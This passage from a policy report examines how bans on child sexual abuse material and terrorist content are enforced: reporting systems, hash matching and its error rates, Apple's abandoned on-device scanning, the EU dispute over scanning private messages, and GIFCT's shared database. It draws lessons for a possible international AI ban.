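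The WeProtect Global Alliance is the political umbrella group for these efforts. It grew out of a 2014 British initiative and an earlier one led by the United States and the EU. It had 345 members in 2025, including governments, companies and charities, according to its *Reflections on 2025*. The alliance publishes research, brings its members together and campaigns for them to do more, but does not run a hotline or investigate anyone. At the end of 2024 it had €843,330 in total assets, most of it already committed to projects, according to its *Abridged financials for ANBI*, a filing for the Dutch tax authorities.

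NCMEC, Safe Online and the IWF together run on roughly $90 million a year, more than two-thirds of which goes to NCMEC. That is a small sum for the central institutions of a global ban, though it excludes police budgets and what companies spend on moderation, which must be far larger. Any one of the governments or companies concerned could afford to fund similar institutions for AI, but a sole funder could also shut them down.

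### More reports than police can handle

The most detailed study of the CyberTipline is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people from companies, police forces and charities, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Many interviewees thought the system enormously valuable, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the findings, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. They also described police officers overwhelmed by the number of reports.

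Police officers had complained for years about the volume of reports. Grossman, in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report*, said the study's real contribution was to highlight a related problem, that police do not feel able to tell which reports matter most. A report about someone who forwarded an old image in outrage can look much the same on arrival as one about someone who is abusing a child now, so officers with time for only some reports may miss the most urgent.

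Companies could supply some of the missing information by ticking boxes on the CyberTipline form, which let them state that an employee has viewed the file or that the image is probably a meme. The first box has legal consequences. US courts have treated NCMEC as part of the government under the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches, and some have held that police need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at. If a company relies entirely on software, or forgets to tick the box, an officer may have to go to a judge before seeing what was reported.

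Reports to the CyberTipline have fallen since the study, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but NCMEC warned that the drop did not mean less abuse, according to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group. The number fell partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral item. Bundling saves officers from opening many reports about one image, but it does not give them more time for other reports.

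The REPORT Act has also added work by requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose by 158 percent to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent to about 113,500. Much of this increase reflects the new requirement. These reports may be more useful to police than reports of another copy of an old image, because they can concern a child in danger now. The law also requires companies to keep the reported data for a year instead of 90 days, which gives slow investigations more time to obtain evidence.

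NCMEC now does more of the sorting itself. It labels images by content and the child's apparent age, which helps police decide what to open first. In 2025 it marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent. That year it also sent US states 1.9 million reports, which would be about 31,000 for each of the 61 task forces if split evenly. No task force could investigate that many, so good sorting matters more than further growth in reporting.

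Some reports are still poor. In 2025, more than 10 percent of companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named twelve companies, including Zoom, Grindr and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, that left this information out of more than half of their reports. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in AI training data, but they contained nothing police could use to find an offender or a victim.

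These reports met the duty to report but did little to help investigators. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to companies in April 2026 about missing details. NCMEC had already seen significant improvements from Amazon's AI division, Grindr and xAI in the first months of that year. Publicly naming companies seems to work on at least some of them.

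The same difficulty would arise with reports of AI incidents. A law that punishes developers for failing to report, but not for reporting badly, gives them a strong incentive to send everything they have. A law on AI incidents should therefore specify what a report must contain and fund staff from the start to read the reports.

### Slow removals and missing hotlines

INHOPE's main argument for its network is speed. *Opening from the Executive Director* (Woolfe, 2026) gives an average removal time of 1.4 days in countries inside the network and 41 days in countries outside it.

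The difference is probably real, but the 1.4-day figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of INHOPE's data. In the 2025 annual report, 10 percent of web addresses were offline within a day, 21 percent within two to seven days, and 69 percent only after more than a week. That last group alone would bring the average for all addresses to at least 4.8 days. Slow hosts outside the network do not seem to explain the discrepancy, since more than half of the confirmed material was in the Netherlands, the United States and Bulgaria, which all have member hotlines. INHOPE cautions that staff enter these times by hand, as a low priority, and that the true times may be shorter.

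Even if both averages are right, hotlines may not explain the whole difference. Countries with hotlines also tend to have police, courts and hosting companies that respond to complaints. A new hotline in a country without those might achieve much less.

Delays also affect the police. In 2025 hotlines passed 53 percent of addresses to law enforcement within a day, down from 72 percent in 2024, and the share that took more than a week rose from 4 to 23 percent. INHOPE thinks this is probably because a growing share of the material is on forums and in places with uncooperative hosts. Reports to hosting companies did not slow down, and 76 percent arrived on the same day, slightly more than in 2024.

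INHOPE traced suspected material to 84 countries in 2025 but had members in only 52, so at least 32 hosting countries had no hotline in the network. Since 2013, the IWF has offered reporting portals for people in places without a hotline. These portals send reports to its analysts in Britain. By 2025 they covered 53 countries and territories, according to Altai Consulting's *Evaluation of IWF Reporting Portals*. A portal lets people report material, but it does not create a local organisation that the police and hosting companies know.

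But missing hotlines explain only part of the problem. The Netherlands, which has a long-established hotline, hosted 36 percent of the confirmed material, and Romania came second with 14 percent. A government that wanted to reduce the total quickly would do better to press hosting companies in these two countries than to open hotlines in thirty others.

### Dependence on a few companies, and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

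Just over 300 companies sent reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75 percent of the reports. If one of the five changed its detection software, or encrypted messages so that it could no longer read them, the world's main source of leads could shrink within months. The company would not be breaking US law, which requires companies to report only what they know about. Most of the 2,000 registered companies reported nothing that year, perhaps because they had nothing to report or had not looked.

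Funding depends on even fewer decisions, and governments made large cuts to international work in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, so any further British money for Safe Online has to come from a shrinking budget. In January 2026 the White House ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the office of the UN special representative on violence against children but not INTERPOL or WeProtect.

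The core institutions have so far avoided the worst of this. NCMEC's income from government contracts and grants rose slightly to $51.7 million in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407397* (2026). The Home Office's grant to the IWF rose from £370,000 to £526,000.

Smaller international grants did less well. In the same year, the IWF's grant from the Oak Foundation fell from £214,000 to £153,000, and its grant from the End Violence partnership, for a chatbot, fell from £139,000 to £76,000. WeProtect's total assets shrank by about a fifth during 2024, before most of the government cuts. Grants for single projects end for many reasons, so these declines do not prove that donors are abandoning the field. But governments have protected funding for services to their own police and citizens better than funding to extend the system to countries that lack it.

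## Matching known images, and Europe's dispute over scanning private messages

Companies that report to the CyberTipline find much of the material through hash matching, in which software compares each picture on their services with a list of pictures already judged illegal. This causes little dispute on public web pages, but its use on private messages has divided the European Union's governments, parliament and privacy authorities since 2020, even though all of them want the material banned.

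### How software recognises a known picture

Companies use two kinds of hash. An exact hash, such as MD5, is a code that depends on every bit of a file. Identical files always get the same code and different files almost never share one by accident, so a match is practically certain to be correct. But saving a photograph at another size or in another format creates a different file with an unrelated code.

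A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. The program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, lays a grid over it and measures how the brightness changes inside each square. The result is a list of 144 numbers, which is nearly the same for two copies of the same photograph.

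A much simpler perceptual hash shows how the comparison works. It shrinks each picture to nine squares, scores each square's brightness from 0 to 9, and assigns 1 to squares brighter than the picture's average and 0 to darker ones.

| Picture | Brightness, row by row | Average | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, which is on the list | 9 8 2 / 8 7 1 / 4 2 1 | 4.7 | 110 110 000 |
| B, a copy of A in another format | 9 8 2 / 8 6 1 / 5 2 1 | 4.7 | 110 110 100 |
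| C, an unrelated picture | 1 2 8 / 2 9 7 / 1 8 9 | 5.2 | 001 011 011 |

The distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. A and B differ in one place, and A and C differ in seven. The operator chooses a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of two, the software correctly matches B to A and ignores C.

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Of the 512 possible nine-digit codes, 46 lie within two places of A's code, so if codes were spread evenly, about 9 percent of unrelated pictures would match A. A threshold of zero would cut that to 0.2 percent but would miss B. Real hashes are far longer, so a system can allow small differences without matching many unrelated pictures, but operators still face the same trade-off.

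Analysts at hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF decide most of what goes on the lists, and companies can share codes for material they have confirmed themselves. A company that receives a list sees only the codes and cannot tell what the pictures show. The software finds copies of whatever is on the list, whether or not it shows abuse, which is why companies could later build a similar database for terrorist content. Users therefore have to trust the people who compile the list.

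Matching also finds only known items. A new photograph or AI-generated image can't be matched until somebody finds it, an analyst confirms it is illegal and its code goes on the list. To find new images, or grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes), some companies use AI classifiers, which estimate how likely it is that a picture or conversation is illegal. Classifiers make many more mistakes than matching does.

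### Why rare material produces many false alarms

Even a very small error rate matters when software checks billions of items and hardly any of them are illegal. Microsoft reported processing 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying just over 26,000 as CSAM, about one in 370,000. These figures appear in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers companies that scan messages under EU rules.

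How far to trust an alert depends on three quantities: the share of all items that are illegal (p), the share of illegal items that the software catches (s), and the share of legal items that it flags by mistake (f). Then:

Share of alerts that are correct = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows what different values of f would mean for 9.6 billion items, assuming Microsoft's 26,000 items were the only illegal ones and the software caught them all.

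| Legal items flagged by mistake | False alerts | Share of all alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 million | 96 | 0.4% |

A seller could truthfully call the software in the second row 99.999 percent accurate, even though nearly four in five of its alerts would be for lawful pictures.

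Hash matching seems to do much better than that. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its matching software flagged in 2024, or 0.54 percent. If Microsoft's flags were equally reliable, about 140 would have been wrong, one for every 70 million items scanned. The base-rate problem is therefore small when software matches known images against a good list.

The share of false alerts is larger for classifiers than for matching known images. At Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators took no action on 13 percent of the cases that software flagged as new material or grooming in 2024, down from 20 percent in 2023. Grooming is probably far more common on an app where strangers meet teenagers than in ordinary email, so the same software would produce a higher share of false alerts on a general messaging service, even if it judged each conversation equally well.

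These error figures are hard to compare. Google and Yubo counted the flags their reviewers rejected. Meta counted only content it restored after users appealed, so its 2024 rate of 0.12 percent leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. Companies had been scanning under a special EU exemption for more than three years, but the Commission still could not say how often the software was wrong.

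A correct match may also be of no use to the police. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on a German digital-rights news site, only slightly more than half of the reports that Germany's federal police receive from NCMEC concern a crime under German law. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, gave two reasons for this in an interview for *Why is 'Chat Control' one of the EU's biggest digital rights fights?* (Kiorri, 2026). He said that some pictures on the lists have never been assessed under European law, and that a hash contains no information about intent, so teenagers who share pictures of themselves or pass something on as a joke get reported too. Fixing these errors requires better lists and better sorting, since more accurate matching would not remove them.

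### Apple's plan to match pictures on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Other companies ran such checks on their own servers, but Apple wanted the phone to do it, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Cryptography would hide the results from everyone, including Apple, until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then look at the matching pictures and, if they were illegal, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

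Apple's 30-match rule addressed the base-rate problem. Apple reported three false matches in a test on 100 million photographs, but to be safe it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. Even at that rate, someone with 10,000 photographs would average 0.01 false matches, so reaching 30 by chance would be nearly impossible if the errors were independent. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. However, offenders with fewer than 30 known images would not be flagged.

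Most critics objected to where the check took place rather than to its accuracy. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. In October 2021, fourteen computer scientists, including several founders of modern cryptography, published *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues). It is the standard case against client-side scanning, which means inspecting content on the user's own device. They worried mainly that software on the device can reach everything on it. Apple would have checked only pictures being uploaded to iCloud, but that limit was only a policy, which an update or a government order could change. The phone's owner also could not tell what was on the list.

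Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add other content. It also promised to use only codes that at least two child-safety organisations in different countries had supplied. The second promise would have guarded against one government corrupting one charity, but much less against a law requiring Apple to search for other material.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. By August 2023 Apple had accepted its critics' main argument. That month it told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, that searching for one type of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

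### What encryption did to the number of reports

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it, which means the company carrying the message cannot compare its pictures with a list of known images. WhatsApp has encrypted all messages this way since 2016, and Meta began to do the same by default on Facebook Messenger in December 2023. WhatsApp still sends NCMEC more than a million reports a year, based on users' complaints and unencrypted material such as profile pictures.

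NCMEC had warned that it could lose more than half of its reports to default encryption. The fall so far is smaller, and its cause is hard to establish. Part of the 2024 drop in the CyberTipline's total came from bundling reports. NCMEC's count of separate incidents, which corrects for bundling, was 29.2 million in 2024, about a fifth below the 2023 total.

Meta's detections of illegal items also fell among EU users, from 3.6 million in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2024, the first full year after the change to Messenger. But the number of files in NCMEC's reports about the EU had already fallen from 5.24 million in 2022 to 3.44 million in 2023, mostly before that change, and it reached 2.65 million in 2024. Encryption cannot explain the earlier fall, and the Commission did not attribute the later one to it. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU, however, rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.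 Encryption probably reduced detection, but these data do not show by how much.

### The EU's temporary exemption and the 2022 proposal

EU law has protected the confidentiality of communications since 2002 through the ePrivacy Directive. In December 2020 the directive began to cover messaging apps and webmail, which made it unclear whether companies could lawfully scan messages on these services. Facebook, which sent most of the world's reports, stopped scanning messages in the EU, while several other companies continued. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the fall in the charity's reports about EU countries at roughly 58 percent.

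In July 2021 the EU adopted a three-year exemption that allowed companies to scan messages for child sexual abuse but did not require them to. In February 2024 negotiators agreed to extend it to 3 April 2026 because the permanent law was not ready (Agence Europe, 2024).

The Commission had proposed that permanent law in May 2022. Every provider would first assess the risk that people would use its service for abuse and take steps to reduce it. If a national authority still saw a significant risk, it could ask a court or an independent body for a detection order requiring the provider to scan for a limited time. Orders could cover known images, new images and grooming. A new EU centre would coordinate the technology and pass confirmed cases to the police. Encrypted services could also receive orders, and in practice could comply only by scanning on users' devices.

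The EU's data-protection authorities warned that this could lead to indiscriminate scanning of ordinary communications, contrary to the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hundreds of scientists signed open letters arguing that no existing technology could reliably find new material or grooming at this scale, and that scanning on devices would defeat the purpose of end-to-end encryption. An order covering a whole service would also affect all its users, including those not suspected of anything.

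Child-protection groups replied to each objection. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* argues that scanning is not mass surveillance, because nobody sees a message unless software has flagged it. Both sides describe the process accurately, but they disagree about whether it is an intrusion for a machine to check everyone's messages.

For encrypted messages, the IWF recommends upload prevention, in which the device checks each picture against a list of known material and blocks any match before encrypting and sending it. This leaves the encryption intact, as the IWF says, but the device still inspects what its owner sends. Only blocking pictures would be less intrusive than also reporting the sender, but it would give the police no leads.

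The IWF is less persuasive when it says that governments could not use the tools against political opponents. It cites legal limits and independent oversight, which do matter, but the software would match any picture added to the list.

The groups' strongest argument is that every copy in circulation harms the victim again, and that a match can lead the police to an offender who is abusing a child now. More than 240 organisations signed Eurochild's *Joint Statement on the end of EU legal basis to detect CSA* (2026), which calls detection at scale "indispensable". The IWF also cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland, in which 88 percent wanted their governments to back an EU law to protect children from online sexual abuse. This shows strong support for the aim, but little about whether people would accept scanning of their own messages.

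### Parliament and governments take opposite positions

Parliament settled its position in November 2023 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in November 2025. According to Paulic (2025), *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, Parliament's version would require companies to scan messages only under a court order, and only those of users already linked to such offences. The Council removed compulsory orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, a summary in a journal of European criminal law. It wanted to let companies continue scanning voluntarily.

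| | Commission (2022) | Parliament | Council (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose messages? | Users of a service under an order | Individual suspects | Any user, if the company chooses |
| Is scanning compulsory? | Yes, under an order | Yes, under a court order | No |
| What would it look for? | Known images, new images, grooming | Known images | Much the same as under the exemption |
| End-to-end encryption | Covered | Excluded | In dispute |

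Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for home affairs, was disappointed by the Council's mandate and preferred Parliament's. Parliament had done more to protect privacy, but its text would at least impose some obligations on companies, whereas the Council's leaves them free to stop scanning.

### The gap of April to July 2026

Three-way talks between the Commission, Parliament and Council began on 9 December 2025. With the exemption due to expire in April, the Commission proposed to extend it by two years. Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension until August 2027 that would exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and ban the scanning of traffic data, such as who wrote to whom, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The Council wanted no changes. Talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy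 Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), which left no extension in place even though a large majority of members had favoured some voluntary scanning.

The exemption expired on 3 April. NCMEC announced that platforms could no longer detect the material voluntarily in the EU. This was an overstatement, since even the IWF accepts that the law does not explicitly prohibit detection without the exemption. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised to continue detection, but complained in a joint statement, quoted in PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* (2026), that they had lost legal certainty. They relied on other grounds, including the EU's Digital Services Act and their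 own terms of service.

The best evidence of what happened after the lapse comes from Germany. Its federal police had warned of a drastic fall in reports. When Meister asked them in June, they were still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but the police said it often fluctuates and they could not establish a link with the lapse. Meister's outlet campaigns against scanning, but the figures come from the police and the interior ministry.

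The 58 percent fall that began in 2020 was therefore a poor forecast for 2026, most likely because Facebook stopped scanning in 2020 and Meta did not in 2026. But the figures cover only Germany, for less than three months. Companies may also have accepted the legal risk because they expected the exemption to return soon, and might not have accepted it for years.

Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, brought the text back in the summer by a procedure that *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (Stan, 2026) calls rarely used. Parliament took the vote as a second reading, in which members need a majority of all seats, rather than of votes cast, to reject or amend the Council's text. On 9 July members passed amendments that excluded end-to-end encrypted services. The Council accepted them on 23 July, with 25 governments in favour, one against and one abstaining. The new exemption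 took effect on 31 July and lasts until 3 April 2028. If it runs its full course, a measure planned for three years will have lasted nearly seven, with one gap.

### Where the permanent law stands

On 22 June 2026 negotiators agreed on an updated directive on the crime of child sexual abuse. It covers new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). A week later, talks on the permanent scanning law ended without a deal. Tar (2026), in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, reported that negotiators had reached compromises on almost the whole text except detection. Another round in late September also failed over the scanning of private chats, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

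By November, the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had reached compromises with Javier Zarzalejos, Parliament's lead negotiator, but negotiators from the other political groups refused to support them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes a confidential German document according to which Ireland was considering approaching those groups' leaders instead. Ireland denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, said Parliament was holding firm because the courts would strike down any law that allowed mass surveillance.

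The latest dispute is again about encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect end-to-end encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies scan on users' devices. Negotiators were also discussing a deal that would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Critics objected that this would give the Council what it wanted and also increase surveillance. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reported that the IWF had pressed Ireland to finish the law "without delay". Negotiators aim to conclude on 8 December, but as of 5 December they had not agreed.

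### Why agreement on the ban did not settle its enforcement

The ban itself places no burden on law-abiding people, but scanning reduces privacy for everyone who sends messages and exposes them to occasional false accusations. Governments could therefore agree on the ban while disagreeing about how much of this harm to accept. The horror of the crime did not settle that disagreement, and it may even have made compromise harder, since one side could be accused of sacrificing children and the other of using them as a pretext.

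A ban on using AI to help build biological weapons would raise similar problems. An AI company can screen what people type into its own service. If it handled a billion conversations a day, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, its staff would receive about 10,000 false alerts a day, or 1,000 for each dangerous conversation. Requiring several warning signs from the same account would reduce false alerts, as Apple's 30-match rule did, but might miss someone who asks only one dangerous question.

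With an open-weight model, any check would have to run on the user's own machine. Apple abandoned this kind of inspection, and the EU has argued over it since 2022.

States that negotiate such a ban should therefore decide at the same time who may search, whose data, and on whose authority. Before any searching starts, they should also agree on how to measure errors. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form only in November 2024, more than three years after companies began scanning under the exemption. The five companies that reported for that year did not use the form because, they said, it had arrived too late.

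## Terrorist content: cooperation without an agreed definition

In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of terrorist content, an early attempt to use the methods developed against CSAM on other material. Governments and companies followed with a voluntary pledge in 2019, and the EU with a law in 2021. Governments had not agreed on how to define terrorism when this work began, and they still haven't.

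### Why the UN has no definition

The UN General Assembly's legal committee has been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 1997. India, which proposed it, told the committee that "narrow differences" were holding it up, according to The Newsmen's *India Urges Immediate Adoption of Anti-Terrorism Pact, Proposes Solution to Ongoing Stalemate*. The differences in wording are narrow, but they reflect a substantial disagreement over whether the definition should exempt people who fight a foreign occupation and whether it should cover what national armed forces do. Governments' answers usually depend on the conflict they have in mind, such as Kashmir or the Palestinian territories.

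States have worked around the lack of an agreed definition by writing separate treaties on particular crimes. *Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism*, an encyclopedia article, lists three that came out of the same talks, on bombings (1997), financing (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005). The UN Security Council also keeps a sanctions list, named after its resolution 1267, of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State). But a treaty on bombings does not specify how a company should handle a video that praises a bomber, and the sanctions list covers only the people and groups named on it.

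Agreement has weakened further in 2026. The General Assembly had adopted every review of its counter-terrorism strategy by consensus since 2006, but on 1 July the United States forced a vote. The text passed 140 to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. In the debate, Ukraine and Russia accused each other of attacking civilians, which Ukraine called terror. Saudi Arabia, speaking for 57 Islamic countries, regretted that the text did not condemn violence against Muslims by right-wing extremists. Ben Saul, a counter-terrorism law expert, reported in ICCT's *A House Divided* that the Assembly could agree only to carry over its 2023 text, and that some delegations had wanted more on extremism and separatism.

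Without an agreed definition, a ban on terrorist content faces two problems. An analyst can usually tell from a child sexual abuse image alone that it is illegal, but a video of an execution may be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence of a war crime in an archive. Governments can also call their opponents terrorists and ask companies to remove what those opponents publish. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the companies' database, warns in *The Definitions and Legislation Project* that relying only on government lists is risky.

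### The companies' shared database

The same four companies founded GIFCT in 2017, and it became an independent organisation in 2020. Its database works much like the lists of known abuse images, except that the entries come from the member companies and GIFCT rather than mainly from hotlines. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic.

The first entry rule admitted only images and videos from groups or people on the UN Security Council's 1267 sanctions list. The companies therefore didn't have to agree on a definition of terrorism, and could point to the Council's decision instead of defending their own. But the list covers only Al-Qaida, ISIL and their associates, so the rule excluded far-right terrorism.

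On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting on Facebook Live. He was not on the UN sanctions list, so the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) had to create a separate label before members could share hashes of his video. It then opened its hash database to recordings that other attackers make of their violence, and added manifestos and branded propaganda after a review in 2021.

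GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These represent only about 408,000 distinct items, almost all of them images and videos, because altered copies of one file can each need their own hash. Some 92 percent of the hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of hashes with such a label |
| --- | --- |
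| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

Most of the database therefore falls into the category that is hardest to define. A threat to attack a named place is a crime almost everywhere, but whether a song or a portrait glorifies terrorism depends on who is judging it.

### The crisis protocol

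Christchurch also showed that companies acting separately could not keep up with a livestreamed killing. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. GIFCT's answer was an incident protocol, which it revised in September 2025. If an attacker has filmed the violence, the protocol now runs as follows:

1. GIFCT's Operating Board, on which the largest member companies sit, decides whether to activate it.
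2. GIFCT reviews the footage and alerts its members and the governments concerned.
3. Members add hashes of the footage under a label for that attack.
4. GIFCT holds a debriefing with governments and civil-society groups.

Two lighter procedures cover attackers who left a large online trail but no footage, and events that are still unclear. GIFCT activated some form of the protocol 35 times between 2019 and the end of 2025. Fourteen of those activations were in 2025, but only two involved hashing an attacker's own footage. Use has grown since. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists five activations for perpetrators' content between 18 September and 21 October 2026, after attacks in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. It is unclear how much of the growth comes from more filmed attacks and how much from a greater readiness to use the protocol.

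About 13 percent of the hashes are labeled with a particular attack. Nearly 120,000 of them, or 5 percent of the database, come from a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. The size of the database therefore depends more on how widely people copied a few videos and how thoroughly members hashed the copies than on how much terrorist material exists.

### The Christchurch Call

Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its 25 commitments are all voluntary, and it does not define terrorism. The United States stayed out in 2019, citing free speech, and joined in 2021. By 2024 the Call had the support of 56 governments, 19 online service providers, 13 partner organisations and more than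 50 civil-society groups, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024).

Fewer than a third of the world's governments support the Call, although doing so requires no change in the law. The Optional Protocol on the sale of children does require legal changes, yet more than three times as many states support it. The Call's support among companies may matter more, since a handful of them carry most of the material, but it has no means of penalising a company that ignores its promises.

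New Zealand stopped funding the Call in 2024, and the Call's supporters moved its work to a charity, which the New Zealand Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists as registered on 27 May 2024. The Hewlett Foundation gave the charity $1 million over two years. GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, which compiles charity filings and news, puts the charity's income for the 2025 financial year at NZ$3.7 million. In March 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York made another two-year grant to help expand the Foundation's joint projects, according to its page *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2026). Private money makes the Foundation less dependent on one government's budget, but two-year grants are a weak basis for a permanent institution.

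### The EU's one-hour orders

The EU went further than either body and made removal compulsory. Under Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since 7 June 2022, a national authority can order any company that hosts content and offers services in the EU to remove terrorist content, or block access to it, within one hour. Companies that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover. Authorities can also require preventive measures from hosts they judge to be "exposed" to terrorist content.

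The EU could write a binding rule because it already had a common definition, in a 2017 directive that lists terrorist offences. Under the regulation, terrorist content includes material that incites these offences, recruits people to commit them or explains how to make weapons for them. The regulation exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. According to *Regulating online terrorist content*, a report on the regulation, companies and users can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it.

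Some governments were slow to implement even this agreed law. In January 2023 the European Commission began infringement proceedings against member states that had not met duties such as naming the responsible authorities, and had closed eleven of the cases by the end of the year.

Authorities have used the orders sparingly and unevenly. Across the EU, they issued 349 in the first nineteen months, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders* (2024), and the number rose after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, particularly in Germany. The German federal police issued 245 in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, and hosts failed to carry out only 0.8 percent of them, or about two orders, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Irish police issued only one order in 2025, their first, according to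 the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. X's *TERREG Report 2025* shows that X removed three accounts and twelve posts after orders that year. X blocks such content only within the EU, so people elsewhere can still see it.

The Commission judged in 2024 that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. It based this on information from governments, Europol (the EU's police agency) and the hosting companies, all of which helped run the system. The high compliance rate is good evidence that hosts obey orders, but it does not show how much terrorist content no order covers.

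German police are sending hosts a rapidly growing number of informal tips, and the company then decides under its own terms of service whether to remove the content. This may be quicker for everyone, but the right to challenge a removal order in court does not cover a removal that follows a tip. The regulation's safeguards therefore apply to a few hundred cases a year, and much of the effort to remove terrorist content falls outside them.

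### Lawful material and war-crimes evidence

The best-documented harm is the loss of evidence. In a 2020 report, *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its own publications and found that 619 of them, about 11 percent, were gone. Many of these items documented attacks on civilians. Investigators rely on such footage. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos posted on social media.

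The Human Rights Watch figure does not show why each item disappeared or whether a shared hash was involved. There is no public figure for mistakes in GIFCT's own database, because only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use it. A mistake there could do more damage than one made by a single company, because 23 services were using the database or connecting to it at the end of 2025.

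GIFCT first replies that members make their own decisions and can leave a matching video online if it is a news report. This is a safeguard when a person reviews the match, as GIFCT's description of the process assumes. But each member chooses how to use the database, and a company with few moderators has little reason to spend time on a video that a larger company has already labelled as terrorist.

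At the end of 2025, only about 2 percent of the hashes had any feedback from other members. GIFCT says the vast majority of this feedback agreed with the label. That is mildly reassuring, but members did not pick these hashes at random, so the feedback may not be representative of the other 98 percent. Some entries can no longer be checked because the company that added them has deleted the original file, as its retention policy may require. The second assessment that hotlines carry out is a stronger check.

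GIFCT also asked START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, to review the database. START recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry these out during 2025. The annual report for that year gives more detail on labels and feedback but still no error rate.

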